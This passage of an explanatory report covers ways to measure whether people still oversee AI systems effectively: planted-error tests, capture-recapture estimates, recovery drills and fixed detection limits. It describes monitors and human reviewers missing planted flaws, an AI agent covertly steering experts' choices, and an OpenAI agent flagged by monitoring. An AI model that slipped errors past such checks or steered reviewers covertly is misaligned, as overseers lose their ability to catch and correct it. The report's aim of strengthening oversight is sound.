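If the pension office worried about careless reviewers, it might require an override rate of at least 8.9%, the level at the start. Reviewers who still catch only 20% of errors could meet this requirement by rejecting 7.7% of correct payments. For every 10,000 payments, they would then catch 200 errors, miss 800 and reject about 690 correct payments. The override rate would be back at its starting level, but pensioners would be worse off than before the requirement, because some would now have to wait for correct payments.

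A target for lowering the override rate is equally risky. Managers who have paid for an AI system may want staff to accept more of its output, and reviewers can satisfy them by looking less closely. If developers also train the system on these approvals, the problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe arises, and the detection rate may fall even if reviewers remain as careful as before.

People may respond to rules about agents in similar ways. If a company limits unattended runs to 30 minutes, users can return every 29 minutes and click "continue". Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells such agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but the study of paid testers supports its point about approvals.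 That study did not test whether people do any better when they monitor an agent and interrupt it. It is also harder for a regulator to check whether people are in a position to intervene than to count approvals.

An organization can reduce these problems by using routine indicators to decide what to investigate, and keeping them out of bonuses and performance reviews. If it needs a target, a detection rate from unannounced tests is harder to manipulate than an override rate, although staff may learn to recognize the tests. Someone other than the managers responsible for the work should calculate each indicator and record any change in its definition, since a manager can improve most of these numbers by redefining "review" or "error".

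The table lists what else can move each indicator and which second measurement would help to explain a change.

| Indicator | What it tracks | What else moves it | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject or change AI output | The AI system's accuracy, mistaken rejections, quotas | Detection rate from direct tests, successful appeals |
| Errors found per hour of review | How productive review time is | Which files reviewers choose to read | Errors in a random sample of all files |
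| Approval time | How long a file is open before approval | Experience, better software, easier cases, distractions | Share of approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file |
| Share of work reviewed | How much work people look at | How the organization divides and counts the work | Share weighted by possible damage, detection rate |
| Share of actions auto-approved | How often people give up approval in advance | Default settings, experience, type of task | Interruption rates on flawed and sound runs |
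| Length of unattended runs | How long an agent works between human actions | Model speed, harder tasks, new users | Actions per run, errors found afterwards |
| Composite index or dashboard score | The overall direction of many measures | Weights, missing data, a few extreme units | Each component, and its spread across units |

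## Measuring oversight with planted errors and recovery drills

The pension office could not tell from its override rate whether its AI system had improved or its reviewers had stopped checking. To find out, it needs the detection rate, which is the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch. Everyday work does not reveal this rate because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Ecologists counting animals have the same problem, since they don't know how many they failed to see.

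A birdwatcher counts 40 warblers in a wood one spring and 20 a decade later. Half the warblers may be gone, or the birdwatcher may be noticing a smaller share of them because of denser trees or worse hearing. The expected count is the number of birds multiplied by the chance of noticing each one, so ecologists try to estimate that chance separately.

Fisheries scientists start with surveys that do not depend on the commercial catch. A research vessel tows the same kind of net for the same length of time at randomly chosen places, including places where fishing crews would not go. Commercial catches can stay high while a stock shrinks, because crews are good at finding the last schools of fish. Choosing sites at random avoids this bias. Similarly, an office can have people read random files as well as the ones its AI system marks as uncertain. But reviewers can overlook errors in the files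 they read, just as a research net misses some of the fish in its path.

Ecologists who count the bats killed by wind turbines measure how many their searchers miss by placing carcasses under the turbines and recording how many are found. If the searchers find 30 of 50 placed carcasses, their detection rate is 60%. If they also find 12 other bats, the turbines probably killed about 20, plus any that scavengers removed. An organization can similarly plant errors in its files to measure how many its reviewers miss. It can also estimate this without planting errors, by comparing what two reviewers find.

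### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

To estimate the size of an animal population, biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If many animals in the second catch have marks, the population is probably small. They call this capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of animals in the two catches, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated population. The formula assumes that marked animals make up the same share of the second catch as of the whole population.

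Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people inspect a program or its specification. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain that each inspector's list of faults takes the place of a catch. A fault that two inspectors both find counts as recaptured.

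Suppose two reviewers separately read the same batch of files. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30 errors. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so they probably missed 5. The lists also give each reviewer's detection rate. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15 errors, or 67%, and the second found 10 of the first's 20, or 50%.

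The formula also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a batch contains 20 easy errors, of which each reviewer catches 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which each catches 20%. Each reviewer would find about 22 errors, and about 17 would be on both lists. The estimate would be 28 or 29 errors, although there are 40. Together the reviewers would have found about 27, so they would conclude that they had missed one or two when they had missed about 13.

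Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents whose errors they already knew. The versions tended to underestimate the number of errors and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. The researchers recommend the jackknife estimator, a version that allows for some errors being harder to find than others. Its simplest form for two reviewers adds half the number of errors that only one reviewer found to the total number found. In the first example, that gives 25 + 15/2, or 32.5 errors instead of 30.

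False alarms raise the estimate. If the second reviewer also reported five things that were not errors, n2 would rise to 20 and the estimate to 40. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used a simple text search to find where one part of the proof used another, then checked the results against the compiled files. Only 81.8% of the results were correct, so the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number (1/0.818). An organization should therefore confirm each reported error before counting it.

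An organization learns almost nothing from the method if one reviewer finds no errors. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to structured work with AI, describes a case in which the tool that did the work found no errors and an auditing tool found 12. The simple formula would divide by zero, so the paper uses a corrected version, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 12. This is only a minimum for the total number of errors. It doesn't show that the auditing tool missed nothing, because a reviewer who finds no errors provides no information about what the other reviewer missed.

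### When reviewers share blind spots

Suppose the files in the first example contain 30 more errors that neither reviewer can recognize. The reviewers still find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 on both lists, so the estimate is still 30, but the true number is 60. They have missed 35 errors instead of 5. More reviewers with the same training would not help, because they would overlook the same 30 errors.

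Whether reviewers miss the same errors matters when an organization pairs a human with an AI and assumes that each will notice what the other misses. *Context Engineering* calculates that two independent tools that each catch 55% of errors will together catch about 80%, since 1 − 0.45 × 0.45 is 0.80. If both tools catch the same errors, the pair still catches only 55%.

People and AI systems can share blind spots because people wrote much of the text the systems learned from, and developers train the systems on human approval. The two reviewers may also consult the same AI assistant. If this raised the overlap in the first example from 10 errors to 14, the estimate would fall to about 21, the same number the reviewers had found. They would conclude that they had missed almost nothing, although they had missed nine of the 30 errors.

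*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such errors are likely when AI agents do research on AI safety. Some of this research has no clear criteria for success, and people judge it in systematically flawed ways. The agents' work could therefore contain undetected errors even if the agents attempt no sabotage. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but capture-recapture could not refute it, because the method accounts only for errors that at least one reviewer can find.

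Planted errors are more useful here because the tester knows how many there are, even if no reviewer can find them. The tester can also include errors that earlier reviewers of every kind overlooked. Some blind spots will remain because testers can't plant kinds of errors that nobody has thought of.

### How to run a planted-error test

The pension office would first have to choose which errors to plant. The best source is real mistakes, such as those found through appeals, audits or complaints. Briand and colleagues used test documents with 15 to 29 faults each. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, these were real faults that the experimenters had put back. If the office invented its own errors, it might choose ones that are easy to think of and therefore easy to notice. The office should sort the errors by type and by the damage they could do, and decide how many of each to plant.

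Someone outside the review team then places the errors. A computer should choose the files, days and reviewers at random, so that the errors do not cluster on quiet days. Each error replaces the AI system's correct output before the reviewer opens the file, and nothing else about the file should look unusual. To ensure that no pensioner receives a wrong payment because of a test, the software has to restore the correct amount after the review, whatever the reviewer decides. The office should confirm that this works before it plants any errors.

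The office should also write down beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer who rejects the file because of a missing signature has not caught a wrong amount. A reviewer who notices the wrong amount but replaces it with another wrong amount has caught the error without correcting it, which the office could record separately. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. They then measured how far off the experts' revised marks were, which can distinguish a reviewer who removes most of an error from one who leaves it alone.

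The test also needs to include payment files without errors, because a reviewer who rejected every file would catch every planted error. If a reviewer catches 90% of the planted errors but also rejects 30% of the correct files, the office should report both figures.

The test is useful for detecting a gradual decline only if its difficulty stays the same. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones. If half the planted errors are easy, the detection rate is 70%. If three quarters are easy the next year, the rate rises to 80% although the reviewers are no better. The office should use the same mix of easy and hard errors every time and reuse a core set whose answers it never reveals. It can add new errors to match the mistakes its current AI system makes, but it should report the core set's results separately, because only those are comparable with the first test.

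### How many planted errors a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real decline. The number of planted errors that each period needs is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, which is the chance that the test reports a change when nothing has changed. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the test detects a real change of the given size.

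The formula gives 294 planted errors in each period to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. The table compares this with the numbers for other changes, including two from the insurer whose detection rate fell over twenty-five delegations.

| Change in detection rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 87.3% (the insurer's first delegation) | 2,166 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 |
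| 80% to 60% | 82 |
| 90% to 42% (all twenty-five delegations) | 15 |

The insurer would need more than 2,000 planted errors per test to detect the effect of one delegation, but only about 15 to detect the effect of all twenty-five. It can therefore detect a large cumulative loss with small tests if it compares each result with the first.

The taxi licensing authority could plant 294 errors a year in its 12,000 decisions, or about 25 a month. The formula treats planted errors as independent trials, although they are not fully independent. If three reviewers handle all 294 and one leaves, the detection rate may change for that reason alone. The authority should record each reviewer's results, at least confidentially, and check whether a decline also appears among reviewers who took both tests.

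### Airport screening and clinical laboratories

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that American regulators already require tests of this kind in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects pictures of weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners are examining and records how often they notice, but it does not publish the detection rates.

Results from a different kind of airport test did become public in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches and metal detectors, whereas projected images test only the person at the screen. Seventy attempts are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since it could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 12%, but they were enough to show that it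 was far too low.

Clinical laboratories must analyze test samples whose correct results only the testing body knows. They must handle these samples alongside patient samples, and they face sanctions if they do badly. For most analyses, federal rules require laboratories to test five samples three times a year and get at least four of the five right each time. This is a weak test of any one laboratory, because one that gets only 70% of samples right would still pass a round 53% of the time.

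Laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests, and this can change the results. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent test samples to 13 laboratories through methadone clinics, so that the samples looked like those of ordinary patients. Error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100% across the laboratories. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. Similarly, an organization that announces its planted-error tests may measure its reviewers' best work rather than their usual work.

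### Apollo's proposal for AI companies

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published in November 2026, Apollo proposes planted-error tests for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. Each company would plant flaws across all of its agents' activity, not only in the work that people read. The main measure is the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

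When people read only part of the work, the measured miss rate depends heavily on where the errors are planted. Suppose the licensing authority plants 294 errors at random among its 12,000 decisions. Staff independently examine 30% of the decisions and catch 80% of the planted errors in them. They confirm the other files in one minute each and catch none of the errors there. About 88 planted errors would be in the examined files, and staff would catch about 71. They would miss the other 223, or 76%. If the authority had planted errors only in the files that staff examine, it would have reported a miss rate of 20%.

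Apollo wants the test to focus on human reviewers, because they are the last defense when monitors fail and because no company has published such a test. A combined figure could hide a decline in their performance. Suppose monitors catch 60 of 100 planted flaws and people catch 30 of the remaining 40. Two years later, better monitors catch 90, and people catch 2 of the remaining 10. The number of missed flaws has fallen from 10 to 8, but people now catch only 20% of the flaws that reach them, down from 75%. Those flaws may be harder to find, so the company would also need to give people some of the flaws that the monitors now catch.

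Apollo's other test covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or shut down an AI agent. The company would occasionally insert a flawed proposal and record whether the person responsible overrides it. If people rarely override these proposals, they could be approving proposals without forming their own judgment.

Such decisions are rare, so the test is imprecise. If a company planted 20 flawed proposals and managers overrode 16, the true override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planting many more would make managers suspicious of every proposal. The company would also need a reliable way to withdraw a flawed proposal before anyone acts on it.

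### What the 86% figure measures

Apollo argues that human approval may not be a human decision. It cites the 86% figure from the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which specialists usually chose the option their AI agent secretly favored.

The figure covers only their four analytical decisions. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). About 86% of people chose one option when the agent favored it, and only about 14% chose that option when the agent favored the other, so the agent's preference moved the choice by 72 percentage points.

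The trial is weaker evidence for the use Apollo makes of it. Apollo is concerned with final approvals, and the closest equivalent in the trial is the specialists' final recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Both options were also defensible at every step, so nobody who followed the agent had overlooked an error. Apollo's test would measure whether people notice that an agent's proposal is wrong. The trial measured how far they defer to an agent when either option is defensible, and people who do so might still reject a bad plan.

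Still, the details suggest that the specialists seldom examined the agent's preference critically. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that in 39% of decisions the specialists neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent usually spoke first, probably before many of them had formed an opinion. Of those who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed, 60% switched. None of the specialists suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views. IT之家 adds that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the effect.

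People also follow suggestions that do not come from AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The listing price swayed experienced real estate agents' valuations as much as students', but unlike the students, the agents largely denied its influence.

KIberblick lists several limits of the Anthropic trial. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side and used a single task with artificial data. The specialists knew the statistical methods but not farming, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. However, an agent not told to take a side chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents have preferences too. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. Two reviewers who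 agree because they use the same model would also make a capture-recapture estimate too optimistic.

An organization could also use the trial's method to measure deference where there is no error to plant. With its staff's general consent, it could randomly select which of two acceptable options its AI system recommends in a sample of real choices. If staff chose the recommended option 55% of the time, recommending an option would have raised its average chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%. If staff followed 75% of recommendations three years later, the effect would have grown to 50 points. A search for mistakes would miss this change because both options were acceptable in every case.

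### Why a good score can be misleading

Apollo acknowledges that planted-error tests probably overstate everyday detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Keeping the program secret is hard in a small team and could damage trust once people found out. A better compromise is to tell reviewers that some files contain planted errors, but not which ones or when. This may make them more careful all year, which is good for the pensioners, but the score would then no longer show how well an office without such tests detects errors. The office should therefore not compare its score with one from before it told reviewers about the tests.

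Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones, even when they look the same. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%. People who seldom find anything seem to give up searching sooner.

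A test day on which half the files contain a known error, like the one suggested above, therefore overstates how many errors the same people would catch in ordinary work. It is still useful for comparing groups that take the same test, such as units with and without AI. To measure everyday detection, an organization has to plant errors about as rarely as they really occur. If a dangerous error occurs in one decision in 1,000, the licensing authority could plant only about 12 a year without making such errors noticeably more common, and would need more than 24 years to plant 294. It could combine its results with those of similar authorities, or accept that it can detect only a very large decline.

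Planted errors may also differ from real ones. The authority can check this by having experienced officers independently re-examine a random sample of real files. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real errors the officers found, the planted ones were too easy to catch. The officers may also miss some kinds of errors, so even the 50% figure could be too high.

A high average detection rate can hide failure on the errors that matter most. Suppose the pension office plants 200 small errors worth $50 each and 20 large ones worth $20,000 each, such as a rule applied to the wrong group of pensioners. If reviewers catch 95% of the small errors and 10% of the large ones, their overall detection rate is 87%, even though they missed 18 of the 20 large errors.

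| | Planted | Caught | Value planted | Value caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 200 | 190 | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| Large errors | 20 | 2 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | 220 | 192 (87%) | $410,000 | $49,500 (12%) |

The reviewers caught 87% of the errors, but those made up only 12% of the errors' total value. Large errors can be harder to notice because each file looks correct by itself and the mistake is in the rule behind it. The office should therefore publish the results for each type of error separately.

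Results can also differ between people. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. An organization that measured only average performance, or only easy cases, could miss a decline among the people it relies on for the hardest cases.

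### Recovery drills

Reviewers who catch an error also need a way to act on it. If the AI system has become unreliable, the organization may have to stop it, do the work without it and return decisions to people. Moon and Boudreaux call this ability "reversibility capacity" and write that it depends on human expertise, institutional knowledge and the infrastructure people need to deliberate. An organization could test it with a drill, much as it tests an evacuation plan by emptying the building, though Moon and Boudreaux do not describe a test.

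The benefits office that went from 600 decisions a week to 2,400 with AI could run a drill soon after it adopts the system and repeat it every year. The results might look like this:

| What the office tests | First drill | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to stop until the AI system's last action | 20 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Decisions that staff can make in a week without AI | 580 | 450 |
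| Past AI decisions, out of 50, that staff can explain, reconsider and reverse | 44 | 20 |

To test whether it can stop the system, the office should have an ordinary supervisor give the order and time how long the system keeps acting. The drill may reveal that only one administrator has the necessary permission, or that the system keeps making payments already in its queue. The number of actions the system takes during the delay matters as well as the delay's length. At 200 payments an hour, a 95-minute delay means about 317 more payments to check and perhaps recover.

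Even when monitoring detects a problem quickly, stopping it can take hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recounts an incident at OpenAI in which automated monitoring flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. Apollo therefore proposes timing every stage from the agent's action through the alarm and review to the remedy. It also warns that many simultaneous alarms can overwhelm reviewers. At Anthropic's usual pace of about 50 transcripts a week, reviewing 5,000 alarms from one incident would take almost two years, although staff would probably work faster in an emergency.

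To measure unaided work, the office could turn the AI system off for a week and count the correct decisions that staff complete. The test days for individual reviewers show whether people can still find errors, but a drill also tests whether they have the forms, software, permissions and staffing they need. For example, staff may know the benefit rules well but no longer have the old calculation sheet.

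The 450 decisions in the later drill are 75% of the 600 that staff made before AI, which shows how much ability the office has lost. They are only 19% of its present workload, which shows how much it depends on the system. Whether the office could cope depends partly on how many decisions are urgent. If 400 a week are urgent, staff could handle those and let most of the others wait, but the backlog would grow by 1,950 a week. The office also needs to check the quality of the decisions, since staff under pressure might reach 450 by reading less.

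To restore human decisions, staff have to reach their own conclusions, not just do the same tasks by hand, and someone must have the authority to put those conclusions into effect. The office can test this by drawing 50 past AI decisions at random and asking staff to find the reasons for each one, judge the case afresh and reverse the decision in a copy of the system. In the later drill, they might find the reasons for 45, reach a confident view on 30 and manage to reverse 20. Most of the failures would then have come after staff had found the reasons, so better records alone would not solve the problem. Where a committee makes the decisions, the office should also use the drill to check whether the human members could outvote any AI members, using the coalitions that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

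Drills can also make an organization look more capable than it is. If managers announce the date, staff can look up old procedures and finish pending work beforehand. Staff may get through a week by working overtime that they could not sustain for two months. A drill may succeed only because one veteran remembers how everything worked, so the office should sometimes run it while that person is on leave. Because a drill can delay benefits for real claimants, the office should begin with a single type of claim and keep urgent cases out until it knows that staff can handle them.

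## Setting limits that count cumulative change

An organization can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them, but it must also decide how far the catch rate may fall before it acts. If managers decide this afresh each time, they are likely to judge each fall against the previous one.

### Why approval one step at a time fails

NASA, the American space agency, approved space shuttle flights in this way. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers did not expect hot gas to damage them. When gas did erode a ring, engineers studied the damage, thought they understood it and cleared the shuttle to fly again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why this seemed reasonable. Flights with less damage or none often followed flights with damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Eventually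 they saw damage so often that they took it to mean the rockets were working as predicted. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". In January 1986 an O-ring failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. It happened despite a four-level review before every launch, meant to make specialists challenge each other's judgments. The upper levels depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, so they confirmed the engineers' conclusion that the damage was safe. The next review then started from that conclusion. Vaughan found the same pattern in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, which came after NASA had for years accepted foam strikes on the shuttle during launch.

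Both cases are disasters that investigators examined afterwards, and Vaughan acknowledges that hindsight draws attention to whatever went wrong. Organizations also accept many small anomalies that prove harmless. The shuttle history shows how step-by-step approval can fail, but not how often it does.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested in the laboratory whether people accept a change more readily when it is gradual. They asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars, each of which held about $10. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found it more than 10% off. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same amount. Both groups saw identical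 estimates in the last six rounds. Those who had seen the jump approved 24% of them, and those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52%. In a second study, with 74 people, the approval rates for the first two rounds at $14 were 12% after a jump and 43% after a gradual rise.

These results are no longer reliable evidence. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had helped repeat one of the studies and had not confirmed the result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data.

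The case against step-by-step approval does not depend on this experiment. The insurer's rule itself allowed all twenty-five delegations, so even a perfectly attentive manager applying it would have approved every one.

People's standards can also become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some purple dots blue, even when told to be consistent and paid for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed. In another study, participants judging whether research proposals were ethical rejected more of the ambiguous ones after clearly unethical proposals became rare.

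Reviewers might react similarly to an AI system. If its serious errors became rare, they might start to reject letters that were correct but clumsy, and the override rate would stay high even though the system had improved. If errors became more common, they might start to accept faults they would once have corrected. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that visual search studies usually find the opposite of the dot result, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. The direction of the change seems to depend on the task. A limit should be based on planted errors with fixed answers, because those answers stay the same even if reviewers change their idea of what counts as an error.

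### Targets, limits and safety margins in fisheries

Fisheries managers try to avoid a series of small concessions by agreeing on fixed values in advance. Under the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, governments should set a target to aim for and a limit that they should have only a very low risk of crossing. Managers who have only a limit may treat it as the goal and fish the stock down to it.

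Managers also need a safety margin because nobody knows exactly how many fish there are. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments around the North Atlantic, often sets a precautionary level above the limit. If the limit is 100,000 tonnes and stock estimates are typically off by about 20%, the usual formula gives a precautionary level of about 139,000 tonnes. A stock estimated at that level has about a 5% chance of actually being below the limit.

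A harvest control rule then fixes how the permitted catch changes with the size of the stock. Managers on the US West Coast have used a "40-10" rule for many groundfish. The normal rate of fishing applies when a stock is above 40% of its unfished size. Below that, the rule reduces the catch more and more steeply, reaching zero when the stock is at 10%. Because everyone knows the consequences in advance, there is less room for bargaining.

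As the 1989 catch limit for northern cod showed, such a rule helps only if managers follow it.

### A fixed limit for detection

A tax office could set a limit for its reviewers in the same way. Its AI system drafts all tax assessments and gets 4% of them wrong, and reviewers read every draft. If the office accepts errors in at most 1% of assessments after review, reviewers must catch at least 75% of the errors, because 4% × (1 − 0.75) = 1%.

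The reviewers catch 90% of errors at first, and the rate then falls by four percentage points a year. The table compares a fixed lower limit of 75% with a rule that allows the rate to fall by up to five points from the previous year.

| Year | Detection rate | Fall from previous year | Wrong assessments after review | Five-point rule | 75% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – | 0.40% | – | Met |
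| 1 | 86% | 4 points | 0.56% | Met | Met |
| 2 | 82% | 4 points | 0.72% | Met | Met |
| 3 | 78% | 4 points | 0.88% | Met | Met |
| 4 | 74% | 4 points | 1.04% | Met | Crossed |

After ten years, the detection rate would have fallen to 50%, and the yearly rule would still allow the decline. In real tests, chance variation would sometimes make the measured yearly fall exceed five points, but the next comparison would again start from the lower rate.

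The fixed limit triggers an alarm only after the office has crossed it, so the office also needs a margin. If the office plants 400 errors a year and the true rate is near 75%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about two percentage points. If the office acts when the measured rate is 79% or lower, it would have less than a 5% chance of missing a true rate of 75% or lower in that year's test. In the example, the office would act in year three.

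The office could then write its own version of a harvest rule:

| Measured detection rate | What the office does |
|---|---|
| 85% or more | It may consider new delegations |
| At least 79% but below 85% | It makes no new delegations and looks for the cause of the decline |
| Below 79% | It gives reviewers more time and returns the most recently delegated tasks to people, until the rate is back at 85% |

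Requiring a return to 85% prevents the office from reversing its decision every time a result moves slightly above or below 79%. Returning tasks to people takes staff time. If the same reviewers did the extra work, they might check even less carefully, so the office would have to hire more people or issue fewer assessments.

The five-point yearly rule is still worth keeping because a fall in detection from 90% to 84% in one year would violate it without crossing the 75% limit.

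### Finding small declines sooner

An organization can detect a slow decline earlier by adding up small shortfalls instead of judging each result separately. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced a method for this in 1954, now called the cumulative-sum chart. Factories use it to notice when a machine starts to drift.

The tax office's 400 planted errors a year amount to 100 each quarter. After each quarterly test, the office would calculate:

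S = max(0, previous S + (90 − result) − 1.5)

S is the running total, which starts at zero, and the result is the detection rate in percent. The 1.5 is an allowance that keeps ordinary bad luck from accumulating. The office investigates when S exceeds a threshold, here 12. If detection falls by one point a quarter, or four points a year, the expected results are:

| Quarter | Detection rate | Shortfall from 90% | Shortfall minus 1.5 | Running total |
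|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 87% | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 86% | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 85% | 5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 84% | 6 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

The chart gives an alarm after a year and a half, when the rate is still 84%. That is two and a half years before the rate crosses the 75% limit. Luck typically moves each quarterly result by about three points, so in practice the alarm could come a few quarters earlier or later. Six quarters of growing shortfalls are probably not bad luck, even though a single result of 84% easily could be.

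The chart works only if the 90% stays fixed. If the office replaced it each quarter with the previous quarter's result, every shortfall would be one point, which is less than the allowance, so the expected total would stay at zero.

Lowering the threshold brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. With a threshold of 6, the expected alarm comes only one quarter sooner than with a threshold of 12. If detection stayed at 90%, the office would have a false alarm about once every nine years at the lower threshold, compared with about once in 65 years at the higher. An agency that ran such charts in 20 offices would have about two false alarms a year at the lower threshold and one every three years at the higher. Staff may start to ignore alarms that usually turn out to be false. An alarm should therefore lead first to a larger test, and to the return of delegated tasks only if that test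 confirms the decline.

### Can an organization see a sudden collapse coming?

All these rules assume that the decline is slow enough to measure, but some ecosystems change abruptly. A clear lake can absorb fertilizer for years and then quickly turn murky, and it may stay murky even after the pollution falls.

In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that many systems show statistical signs before they reach a tipping point. As a system approaches that point, the forces that restore its balance weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a lake normally corrects half of any disturbance within a week. If it later corrects only a tenth each week, it needs more than six weeks to correct half. New disturbances then arrive before the lake has recovered from earlier ones, so the variance of its fluctuations roughly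 quadruples. Scheffer and colleagues pointed to such signs in models and in records of abrupt climate changes in the distant past.

In *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (2010), Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham used ecological models to show that two warning signs, higher variance and slower recovery, depend on a particular kind of smooth approach to a tipping point. Populations with more complicated dynamics can shift abruptly without showing either sign first.

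Carl Boettiger and Hastings pointed out in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) that researchers often test warning signals on systems already known to have collapsed. But a stable system can also collapse by chance, and its record just before the collapse may look like a gradual loss of stability. In simulations with no approaching tipping point, selecting only the systems that collapsed made the warning signals appear. To judge how useful a signal is, researchers also need to know how often it appears in systems that do not collapse.

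Nobody has shown that organizations lose control of AI through tipping points of this kind, but slower recovery could still show that reviewers have little spare capacity left, whether or not a collapse is near. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and receive 80 hours of new work, they can clear a 60-hour backlog in three weeks. If they receive 95 hours, they need twelve weeks, and at 100 hours they never catch up. An organization could therefore track how long its reviewers take to recover from an outage or a week of staff illness.

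Rising variance is harder to use. After eight quarterly tests, the true variance of the results could plausibly be from less than half to about four times the estimate. Daily figures such as the backlog would provide more data, but holidays and tax deadlines can also make them fluctuate.

An organization can also lose control abruptly. A software supplier might remove the approval step in an update, or a merger might eliminate the review team, and earlier tests would have shown no decline. Such events should trigger an immediate review, even if the next test is months away. Since there may be no time to rebuild skills afterwards, the organization also has to preserve its ability to work without AI while test results are still good.

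### Who should keep the baseline

The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Vaughan recounts that the safety staff at each center still depended on money from the programs they oversaw, and that later budget cuts reduced their numbers again. After the Columbia disaster, investigators recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

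Independence alone was not enough at NASA. Its outside safety panel inspected the agency infrequently, and safety staff generally heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious. An outsider who keeps an organization's baseline therefore needs the original test results, not just the managers' summary. The national audit office could do this job for a public agency, and an auditor who reports to the board could do it for a company.

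The keeper would hold the limit, the baseline and the core set of planted errors. Each version of the limit would come with a date, the reason and evidence for the change, and the name of the person who requested it. Old versions would stay on record so that anyone could compare the latest result with the first limit as well as the current one.

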